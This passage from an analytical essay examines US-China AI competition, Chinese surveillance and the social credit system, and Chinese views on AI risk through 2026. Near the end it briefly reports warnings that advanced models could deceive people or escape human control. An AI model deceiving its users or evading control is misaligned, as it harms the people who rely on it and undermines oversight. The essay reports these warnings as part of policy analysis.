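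The Pentagon's requests for AI funding rose by about 31 per cent a year between 2021 and 2024, far above Wallace's threshold. But Wallace measured whole military budgets, and AI was too small a part of the American one to affect its growth much. China's whole military budget did grow quickly, tripling between 2007 and 2017 according to Allen. That is nearly 12 per cent a year, or less if his figure is not adjusted for inflation. American military spending fell for part of that decade, so the two build-ups did not coincide, and most of the Chinese increase came before AI was a military priority.

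Evidence that each side was responding to the other is stronger. Chinese officers had studied the Third Offset before 2017. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and presented it as a way to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre still put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the American defence budget. He described an "adoption competition", which favours the armed forces that best reorganise themselves around the technology. The American and Chinese programmes now fit the ordinary idea of an arms race better than they did in 2017, but they still do not meet Wallace's definition.

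The rivalry has also had limits. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, five years after Pascal and Hwang had supported official talks on AI in nuclear command. The leaders' statement was not a treaty and did not provide for inspections. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such assurances. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a nuclear launch. The statement also does not prove that there was no arms race, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements during theirs.

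### Did talk of a race create one?

Some critics go further and argue that Americans helped cause the race by describing it. Arbel and Tokson explain how this could happen. Officials who believe they are in a race invest faster. The other government takes the investment as a sign of hostile intent and responds, and its response then looks like proof that the race was real all along.

American policy now openly treats AI as a race. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race", and the plan's opening line describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance". In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" After the plan's release, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to bring AI into many of their systems and told them that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not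 reliably do what people intend. This is very close to what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared in 2018.

Defenders of the race reading can answer that talk of a race did not create the rivalry, and the order of events supports them on military AI. Chinese officers were holding seminars on AlphaGo and studying the Third Offset in 2016, when hardly anyone used the phrase "AI arms race". Project Maven also predates the State Council's plan. Each military had reason to watch what the other was building, whatever journalists called it. The race talk was also partly a response to Chinese policy. Even Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it reflected "real shifts in strategy", including China's announced goals.

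The critics have a better case on AGI, or human-level general AI. By 2024 a congressional commission wanted an American programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build it first. Transformer found little sign of a matching Chinese effort. The Chinese government had not gathered the country's computing power into one place, which a serious state programme would probably require. Its planning commission compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Several Chinese companies said they were pursuing AGI, but they had far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

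Rendall and colleagues likewise concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any person. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), however, sees two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a few companies and the other between the United States and China. Both views can be partly right, since Chinese laboratories can compete hard with American ones without their government making AGI a national goal.

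It is harder to show that American words changed Chinese behaviour. Transformer reported that when the White House published its 2025 plan, Samm Sacks of New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. That is what the theory predicts, but it is a single anecdote, and Transformer's article draws on a paper its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, a leading critic of the race story.

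American actions had clearer effects. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Triolo described how a general concern about the misuse of AI became a policy of slowing China down, which led to the export controls of October 2022. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* described a "snowball effect", in which American controls and Chinese retaliation push each government towards harsher measures. Belief in a race helped to justify those controls, so it probably made the technological conflict worse. But China already wanted to depend less on foreign technology before 2022, and the escalation has mostly involved trade restrictions, not weapons.

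Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the story of a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", which does not contradict his 2018 remark about real shifts in strategy. In 2017 China was competing for leadership in AI, and its armed forces wanted to use the technology against a stronger American military. There is little evidence that its government was trying to reach superhuman AI first and dominate the world with it. That idea took hold mainly in the United States and was most influential after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

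## Was AI meant for social control?

Many Western readers thought China wanted AI mainly to watch and control its own people. They often treated two claims as one. The first, that China was building AI surveillance, above all in the western region of Xinjiang, was true, and internal documents leaked in 2019 confirmed much of what human rights researchers had reported. The second was that a national "social credit" system would use AI to give every citizen a single score. No such score existed, and specialists were already correcting the claim in January 2018.

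### What the plan said

The 2017 plan gives some direct support to the view that AI was meant for social control. In DigiChina's translation, AI will allow the authorities to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner". "Group cognition" here means what large numbers of people are thinking. The same sentence gives AI an "irreplaceable role in effectively maintaining social stability", and in Chinese official language "stability" includes the absence of protest.

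Just before that sentence, the drafters gave other reasons for using AI in society. They cited China's ageing population and strained environment, and they expected AI to improve schools, medical care, pensions and city services. Building an "intelligent society" is one of the plan's six main tasks and has four parts.

| Part | Examples of what the State Council wanted |
|---|---|
| Services | Teaching assistants, surgical robots, diagnosis from medical images, home health monitoring for old people |
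| Governance | Data platforms for running cities, analysis of evidence in courts, traffic control, pollution forecasts |
| Public safety | Video analysis, biometric identification, police products, food safety checks, earthquake and flood warnings |
| Social interaction | Virtual reality, assistants that respond to emotions, a "new social credit system" |

The plan openly includes political control among its aims but does not make it the main one. Ding considered economic benefit the "primary, immediate driving force" behind Chinese AI, but he also took the political uses seriously. He wrote that China was exploring ways to predict unrest before it spread, that officials had praised predictive policing, and that AI could help censors find patterns in huge numbers of messages. He thought other governments might want to copy this if it worked.

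### Xinjiang

The best early evidence came from outside the AI debate. In February 2018, Human Rights Watch (2018) described a police computer system in Xinjiang called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It collected number plates and identity card numbers from checkpoints and housing compound entrances. It also drew on records of people's health, family planning, bank accounts and vehicles. Officials who visited homes had to report anything "unusual", and one interviewee gave owning many books as an example. The platform then sent "predictive warnings" to checkpoints so that officers knew whom to stop.

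Human Rights Watch had also obtained a copy of the mobile app that officials used to connect to the platform. Its researchers reverse-engineered the app, finishing in February 2019. Human Rights Watch (2019) published the results that May, showing which kinds of people and behaviour the system flagged. The authorities sent some of the people it flagged to political education camps.

In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the China Cables, the first leak of classified Chinese documents about this predictive policing. The system flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in six days, according to a bulletin cited in The Irish Times' *China Cables*. The newspaper reported that the authorities considered most people flagged in this way fit for detention or internment. The Chinese government rejected the allegations. According to the website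 CCP Deconstructed, the UN human rights office later found that serious violations in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity.

The bulletin is dated 25 June 2017, almost four weeks before the State Council released its AI plan. The plan endorsed this kind of policing but cannot have started it.

It is less clear how much of the platform was AI. Much of its information came from officers at checkpoints and on doorsteps, and it mainly combined existing records and sent someone to check anything that looked odd. This is strong evidence of computerised mass policing, but weaker evidence of advanced machine learning. The authorities in Xinjiang also bought AI, however. In *AI-tocracy*, a study of Chinese facial recognition, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that the regional government had issued almost 40 per cent of the security contracts that went to facial recognition companies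 there.

Outside Xinjiang, surveillance was widespread but disjointed. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* lists several national programmes, including Skynet, Safe Cities and Sharp Eyes, and describes camera coverage as almost nationwide. It also finds that regions used inconsistent standards, which made it hard to combine their data. Western readers were right about the scale of Chinese surveillance, but China had no single system that could follow anyone anywhere.

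### What social credit was

The social credit system grew out of an attempt in the 1990s to help banks lend to people with no financial history. From about 2011 the government broadened it to address fraud, unsafe food and unpaid debts, and in 2014 the State Council issued an outline for building the system by 2020.

In China Law & Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (2018), Jeremy Daum, a Yale researcher who translated many of the rules into English, explained the problem the system was meant to solve: a company caught selling dangerous food could close and reopen under another name. Giving every company and person one permanent number makes a bad record harder to escape.

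The main tool is the blacklist. An agency lists people or companies that have seriously broken the rules in its own field, and other agencies then add their own penalties. The list with the widest effects covers people who have not obeyed a court judgment, usually by failing to pay a debt. More than 40 government bodies help enforce it, and someone on it may be unable to fly, buy luxuries or take certain jobs. Creemers (2018), in *China’s ‘Social Credit System’ Isn’t What It Sometimes Seems*, stressed that these lists involve no points, so a person is either on a list or not.

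AI had almost no part in the social credit system. The only automated step Creemers could document was a central system that flagged anyone who appeared three or more times on the agencies' lists of lesser offenders. In *China's Social Credit System*, Creemers (2018) called the whole arrangement "a relatively crude tool" and an "ecosystem of initiatives" rather than a single system of social control.

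### How the single score spread

Much of the confusion came from Sesame Credit, a private programme linked to the online retailer Alibaba. Sesame scored its users, but joining was voluntary, and it rewarded high scores without punishing low ones. One of its executives said that someone who bought nappies would seem more trustworthy than someone who played computer games all day, though the company later denied that purchases affected scores. Many journalists took Sesame for a model of the government's system, but the central bank had refused it a licence to provide credit scores.

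Other details seemed to fit. Some cities were testing their own points schemes, and the 2014 outline ended in 2020, which many reports took as the date when a complete national system would start. *The China dream goes digital*, a collection by Godement, Stanzel and colleagues for a European think tank, refers in its introduction to "a nationwide 18-digit code for all individuals who are rated" by trustworthiness. The code identifies people and doesn't rate them, but a reader could easily have mistaken it for a rating.

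By the autumn of 2018, the idea had reached the White House. The China Project's *Social credit system* (2018) quoted Vice President Mike Pence, who called social credit "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". He mentioned it alongside the mass detentions in Xinjiang. This weakened the true claim about the detentions, because anyone who could show that the score was a myth had a reason to doubt that claim too.

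Some of the best-informed analysts also repeated the error. Ding's March 2018 report set out to correct four myths about Chinese AI, yet Ding wrote that the proposed system would constantly monitor each citizen and "rank his or her level of trustworthiness". Citing a 2017 WIRED article, he wrote that the score would affect mortgages, jobs and children's school places. He added that national implementation was at an early stage and that new privacy rules might prevent it. But a correction was already available. In January 2018, China Digital Times' *Jeremy Daum on China’s Social Credit System* (2018) had described Daum as a consistent critic of such coverage.

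The plan itself may have contributed to the mistake. Its one sentence on social credit proposes combining AI with blockchain, a shared digital record that is hard to alter, to build a "new social credit system". Although the sentence does not mention scores or ranking, it shows that officials hoped to use AI in social credit.

### The corrections, and what they left open

Creemers and Daum differed on how much the city scores mattered. Daum told China Law & Policy that a bad score had no real consequences beyond perhaps some shame, while a good one might bring a small reward such as free lawn mowing. Creemers pointed to the city of Rongcheng, where a poor rating could exclude someone from government jobs and contracts. Some local scores therefore had consequences in 2018, even though no national score existed.

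Those local schemes later became weaker. MERICS reported that the central authorities had banned punishments for low scores and that taking part was now voluntary. Only about 5 per cent of people in Xiamen and 15 per cent in Hangzhou had activated an account. Suzhou dropped a plan to penalise video gamers, and Weihai decided not to count jaywalking. Officials in 28 model cities had blacklisted just over 700,000 people and companies, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the cities' population. Many of these officials kept their records in ordinary spreadsheets.

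MERICS concluded that there would be no unified social credit score and that the original plan had never included one. It called social credit the least digitised of China's technology-based monitoring schemes. A revised law of 2021 also signalled that a person should review machine-collected evidence. By MERICS's last update, in May 2022, the AI-driven version that Western readers had feared was no closer to existing.

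The real system could still be harsh, even without AI. One company that had not paid a fine of about 600 yuan was put on the same blacklist as firms that had defaulted on billion-yuan loans. Authorities in Inner Mongolia threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools that taught in Mandarin. During the pandemic, the city of Anqing blacklisted someone for posting a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid patient.

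The misreading persisted despite corrections. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (2021) found that the image of a single score had become entrenched in the West, partly because some academics were discussing what social credit could become instead of what it was. Creemers had given a reason to doubt that the system was built to crush dissent, writing that the government had "other, much more targeted and scary tools at its disposal" for that purpose.

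### Did police contracts help Chinese AI companies?

If the Chinese state wanted surveillance, its purchases might also have strengthened Chinese AI companies. A company that runs face recognition for the police may get access to huge amounts of street video, which it can also use to train software for shops. One 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

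Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman tested this idea in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022). They identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies and found 28,023 contracts between them and police or other security bodies from 2013 to 2019. They then counted the new software each company registered with the government.

The economists compared companies that won contracts only with each other, because stronger companies win more work and comparing them with companies that won none would be misleading. They called a contract "data-rich" if the local authorities had bought an above-average number of high-resolution cameras for the size of the population, and "data-scarce" if they had not. They then compared the two groups using a difference-in-differences method.

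Three years after their first contract, companies with data-scarce contracts had released an estimated 5.8 additional commercial products, and those with data-rich contracts about 7.7. The difference, 1.9 products, is 20.2 per cent of what the companies had typically produced before. Companies with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, but the two groups had grown at similar rates beforehand, which makes it more likely that the data caused the difference.

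Counting registered products is a rough measure of innovation. A product may be trivial or unprofitable, and the program that sorted products into commercial and government software had a median accuracy of only 72 per cent. Places with many cameras may also be better for business. The economists checked for this, for example by leaving out Beijing and Shanghai, and still attributed most of the gain to data.

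In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues asked whether political control in particular was driving the purchases. They used 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a worldwide news database. Local police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest in their area. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation led to a rise in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations.

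Something else, such as fast economic growth, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore also ran an analysis using only unrest that they could predict from the weather, since a thunderstorm may keep protesters at home but gives the police no reason to buy software. Their main estimate by this method was nearly twice as large, at 0.38, but it depended partly on how a computer randomly divided the data. Across 100 such divisions, the median estimate was 0.24. The smaller figure is safer to rely on, and it still supports the finding.

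The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that usually brought people onto the streets led to less unrest where the police had already bought more facial recognition. Similar purchases by bodies such as banks, hospitals and schools had no such effect. The companies gained too. Two years after a first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent, and was three times as likely to have begun exporting. Exports were rare, though, with 176 deals among all the companies.

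The researchers warned against concluding that China's political stability rested mainly on AI, or that its AI innovation came mainly from repression. Their results concern facial recognition, where the police hold data that private companies cannot easily get elsewhere. This is much narrower than the general data advantage Lee had described. Police purchases of facial recognition had been rising steadily since 2013, four years before the State Council published its plan.

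## Did Chinese officials and researchers worry about the dangers of AI?

Lawyers, company researchers and officials in China were discussing the ethics and safety of AI by the end of 2017, though reports of police surveillance made it easy to assume that nobody there gave much thought to either. Until 2019, they wrote mostly about unemployment, privacy, crime and political stability. Losing control of very advanced AI was a minor theme, and it became prominent in official statements only from 2023.

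People drew policy conclusions from the assumption. In DigiChina's *Online Symposium*, a set of expert comments from early 2019, Justin Sherman described an argument then circulating in democratic countries. According to this argument, China would develop AI faster because it had no scruples, so Western developers who stopped to deal with bias or security flaws would only fall further behind.

### Evidence from Western conferences and petitions

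Ding called the belief that China had "little to no discussion" of AI ethics and safety one of four myths, but his 2018 report also contains the best early evidence for that belief.

| Activity | People counted | At Chinese institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar conference on beneficial AI, California, 2017 | over 150 | 1 |
| Researchers with grants from the Future of Life Institute's AI safety programme | 37 | 0 |
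| AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons | 3,462 | 3 |

The one attendee at Asilomar from a Chinese institution was Andrew Ng, who then worked for Baidu but had left by the time Ding wrote. The letter's three signatories from Chinese institutions all worked at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, so none came from the mainland. If the signatories had matched China's share of AI experts in Ding's index, about 450 would have been Chinese, so chance cannot explain the shortfall.

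But all three figures concern a single organisation, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. It ran the conference, the grants and the letter, and its contacts were mostly in North America and Europe. A researcher at a Chinese state university may also have risked more than an American by signing a foreign petition about weapons. Paul Triolo and Charlotte Stix pointed out in the same symposium that China lacked true non-governmental organisations in this field. Much of the Western debate took place in such organisations, while the Chinese debate took place in companies, universities and government institutes.

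Ding concluded only that China engaged little with Western institutions on AI safety. A year later Allen made a broader claim, that Chinese AI researchers seemed less concerned about autonomous weapons than Western ones. He cited the figure for the open letter as support but added that the evidence was limited. A survey of Chinese researchers would have been a better test. The figures do show that very few of them belonged to the circle where Western ideas about uncontrollable AI were developing.

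### The debate inside China

The State Council's 2017 plan listed several dangers of AI, including that it might disrupt employment, unsettle the law, violate privacy and complicate international relations. Besides the timetable for ethical norms and laws, the plan called for a code of conduct for designers, rules on who is liable when AI causes harm, and tests of how far people can understand a system's decisions. In DigiChina's translation, the government was to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on "social ethics" in the long term. Ding noted that the plan gave few specifics.

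In November 2017 Tencent's research institute and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, published a book on AI as a national strategy. One chapter discusses in detail the principles researchers drew up at Asilomar, and calls for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. The second phrase, which is Ding's translation, probably alludes to the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, in which a monk recites a spell to tighten a band around the disobedient Monkey King's head.

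The book also treated AI law and ethics as an opportunity for China. It called for the country to go from follower to leader in the field, much as the State Council wanted it to lead in the technology. Ding thought AI might be the first technology for which China succeeded in setting international standards. A Huawei director had just become chairman of a new international standards committee on AI, and its first meeting was to be in Beijing. The ambition to lead gave Chinese institutions a reason to write about ethics whether or not they were worried, but also a reason to take part in international work on the subject.

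Participants at a CAICT seminar to launch the book disagreed. Shen Weixing, dean of Tsinghua University's law school, considered AI an unstoppable trend that people should embrace and not worry about too much. Li Guobin, who ran an institute for communications law in Beijing, wanted scholars to deal with the legal problems before they arose. Ding also found leading figures in Chinese AI who dismissed calls for regulation altogether.

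CAICT published a white paper on AI security in September 2018, and DigiChina translated parts of it. The white paper covered faulty algorithms, biased training data, leaks of private data, unemployment and threats to China's "political system security", and acknowledged that Chinese research on AI security lagged behind research on applications. CAICT's researchers had also read American work closely, and according to Allen they summarised a 2017 report he had co-written.

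The white paper's idea of security, however, differed from that of most Western writers on AI ethics. It listed censorship and the monitoring of public opinion among the useful security applications of AI. Maarten Van Horenbeeck of New America observed in the symposium that it treated privacy as a matter of data leaks, not mass collection. Someone could therefore share its concern about privacy and still approve of the police databases in Xinjiang.

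Tan Tieniu's lecture to lawmakers in late 2018 also mixed caution with enthusiasm. In DigiChina's translation, he divided opinion into an "angel camp" and a "devil camp", whose members thought AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He cited the Asilomar principles and a British and American report on malicious uses of AI. He said that China's laws and risk management were "relatively lagging" and that this might hold back the development of AI. But he called the idea that robots would rule the world within 30 years a misconception, and he wanted scientists to calm the public's fears.

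Two sets of nonbinding principles followed in 2019. In May the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a new research institute, issued the Beijing AI Principles with leading universities and companies. In June an expert committee under the science ministry issued national governance principles, whose themes included fairness, privacy, shared responsibility and controllability. By October a standards institute under the industry ministry had compiled a list of China's existing AI security standards. The list is available in English in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019).

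### Chinese warnings about an arms race

Chinese officials also spoke about the danger of war. In July 2018 Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, told a large international conference in Beijing that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed about the "threat of the new technology to mankind". She wanted countries to cooperate to prevent it.

Allen heard more specific fears in private. One official thought AI would make governments more willing to attack because they would risk fewer of their own soldiers. Others expected misunderstandings to escalate into unintended conflicts because there were no agreed norms for using such systems. A scholar at a Chinese military think tank favoured "mechanisms that are similar to arms control" for AI in cyber operations and robotics, but recognised that they would be difficult because AI is cheap, spreads easily and would be hard for inspectors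 to monitor.

In their white paper, the CAICT researchers recommended that China "avoid an AI arms race between countries" and make AI more consistent with human values. This is one sentence in a long list of recommendations, and elsewhere they urged China to seize the initiative in international competition. In the symposium, Elsa Kania objected that the researchers had described American and Russian military AI as part of a new arms race without mentioning China's own programmes.

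Chinese officials also had diplomatic reasons for such statements. Allen noted that Fu played an important role in presenting Chinese interests to American think tanks. In September 2018 Vice-Premier Liu He told technology executives in Shanghai that countries could solve AI's potential problems together. Dai pointed out in *China urges AI elites to unite in 'global village'* that Liu gave this conciliatory speech during the trade war with the United States. China was behind in the technology, so it had an interest in slowing an arms race and keeping its access to foreign research. But self-interest does not rule out real concern, and the private remarks Allen collected are too specific to be mere slogans.

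### The 2018 position on autonomous weapons

Allen was doubtful mainly because China's military AI programmes went ahead and its companies exported armed drones and surveillance systems. He thought the strongest sign of possible insincerity was a paper that China submitted in April 2018 to a United Nations group on lethal autonomous weapons. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) quotes in full the five characteristics that China gave for such a weapon. The last column below gives an example of what each one excludes.

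| Characteristic | China's description | Example of what it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Able to kill | An unarmed surveillance drone |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | A drone whose operator approves each strike |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Any weapon with a working off switch |
| Indiscriminate effect | Kills and maims regardless of conditions or targets | A missile that attacks only tanks |
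| Evolution | Learns by itself and goes beyond human expectations | Any weapon whose software stays fixed in use |

Kania read the list as covering only weapons that had every characteristic on it. Hardly any army would want a machine that killed everyone and that its own side could not stop, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so a ban on this basis would have required China to give up almost nothing. The Chinese military's own dictionary had defined AI weapons much more broadly in 2011, as weapons that use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically.

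Allen wrote that China had supported a ban in this 2018 paper, but Kania found no such support in it. China had backed a binding agreement in a 2016 paper, but in the 2018 paper it asked only for full consideration of how existing law applied. The Chinese delegation called for a ban a few days later, in a statement on 13 April. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) welcomed the statement and added China to its list of countries in favour, which grew from 22 to 26 that week.

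The delegation had stressed that the ban should cover only the use of fully autonomous weapons, so countries could still develop, build and store them. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms. Kania suspected that China wanted to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose armed forces are more exposed to public opinion, while keeping its own options open.

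Allen did not think any of this proved that Chinese officials were insincere. Governments have often lamented arms races while taking part in them, because each feared the consequences of holding back alone. The narrow definition is good evidence that China would not give up weapons it expected to need, but much weaker evidence about whether its officials feared accidents or escalation. The United States, Russia, Israel, France and Britain rejected a ban outright, so China was not alone in protecting its programmes.

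China kept to this position in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which uses the same five characteristics to define "unacceptable" weapons, which an international agreement could prohibit. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous but must remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Many weapons fit neither category. For example, a missile that can tell a tank from a bus is not indiscriminate enough to prohibit, but it is not acceptable either if nobody can recall it.

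### Which dangers the early texts were about

A government can take the risks AI poses to jobs, privacy or social order very seriously and still consider it science fiction that people might lose control of systems more capable than themselves.

| Text | Main concerns | On very advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| State Council plan, 2017 | Jobs, law, privacy, social stability | The unexplained phrase "robot alienation" |
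| Tencent and CAICT book, 2017 | Regulation, law, training | A discussion of the Asilomar principles, some of which concern superintelligence |
| CAICT white paper, 2018 | Cyberattacks, data, unemployment, political security | General AI as a goal for research |
| Tan's lecture, 2018 | Gaps in the law, privacy, ethics | Rule by robots within 30 years a misconception |
| Beijing AI Principles, 2019 | Fairness, privacy, responsible use | A call for research on risks from human-level AI and superintelligence |
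| National governance principles, 2019 | Fairness, privacy, shared responsibility | A call for continuing research on risks from "more advanced" AI |

The early texts are overwhelmingly about the first kind of danger. The exceptions are brief, and the clearest are from 2019. Fu had warned of a threat to mankind, but in *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* she called superintelligence "still a far reach" (Fu, 2019). Many Western AI researchers would have agreed with her at the time.

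The phrase "secure and controllable" appears throughout Chinese AI policy, but it does not necessarily show worry about the dangers of AI. *Anquan* is ambiguous, and "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology, as Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS explained in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments from July 2026. A reader who took every use of "controllable" as a warning about runaway machines would greatly overestimate that fear.

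### What China did later

Between 2021 and 2023 China's internet regulator and other agencies issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, on synthetic images, voices and video, and on generative AI. Users gained the right to switch off personalised recommendations. Companies had to label synthetic material that might mislead people, and to register algorithms that could influence public opinion. Chatbot output had to conform to "core socialist values". The generative AI rules took effect in August 2023, a year before the European Union's AI Act entered into force.

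These rules disprove the assumption that China would let its companies develop AI without restraint. They closely match the early texts in dealing with privacy, consumers and, above all, political order. They did not require developers to test whether a model might escape human control.

China raised that danger more often in its diplomacy. In July 2023 its ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. In November China joined the United States and other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, issued at a summit in Britain. The signatories recognised that advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm, including through unintended problems in controlling it, but they accepted no binding obligations.

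MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Zhang's speech and many similar statements. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition in AI to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. That June the computer scientist Andrew Yao called for attention to "existential risks" and warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. Yao helps lead China's AI safety institute, along with Xue Lan, who chaired the committee behind the 2019 national principles, and Yi Zeng, who helped draft the Beijing principles. MIRI, an American research group, campaigns for international limits on advanced AI and chose statements that suggest China would cooperate. The collection is therefore better evidence that such views exist in China than that they guide its policy.

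Chinese institutions also began to write more detailed guidance. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing risks, including loss of control, from the most capable models. In September a national standards committee revised its AI safety framework and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Both frameworks were voluntary.

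At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for constant improvement of measures "to forestall loss of control" and for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. Arcesati knew of no earlier occasion when he had specifically mentioned loss of control over AI. She was not sure that he used the term as Western safety researchers do, to mean systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

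The speech also served Chinese diplomacy. China Daily's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He was very likely referring to American export controls. The day before, 29 countries had agreed to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, according to DW.

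In DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group attributed the change to the progress of Chinese models. While those models lagged, officials considered the safety of the underlying models a distant problem and thought it enough to regulate applications. They took model safety more seriously once Chinese models approached the frontier. Even so, Lu found that China still placed only modest requirements on the models themselves.

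Xi also reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI, which is hard to reconcile with always keeping AI under human control. A company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected the government to respond with more testing before release and stricter rules on what developers may publish.
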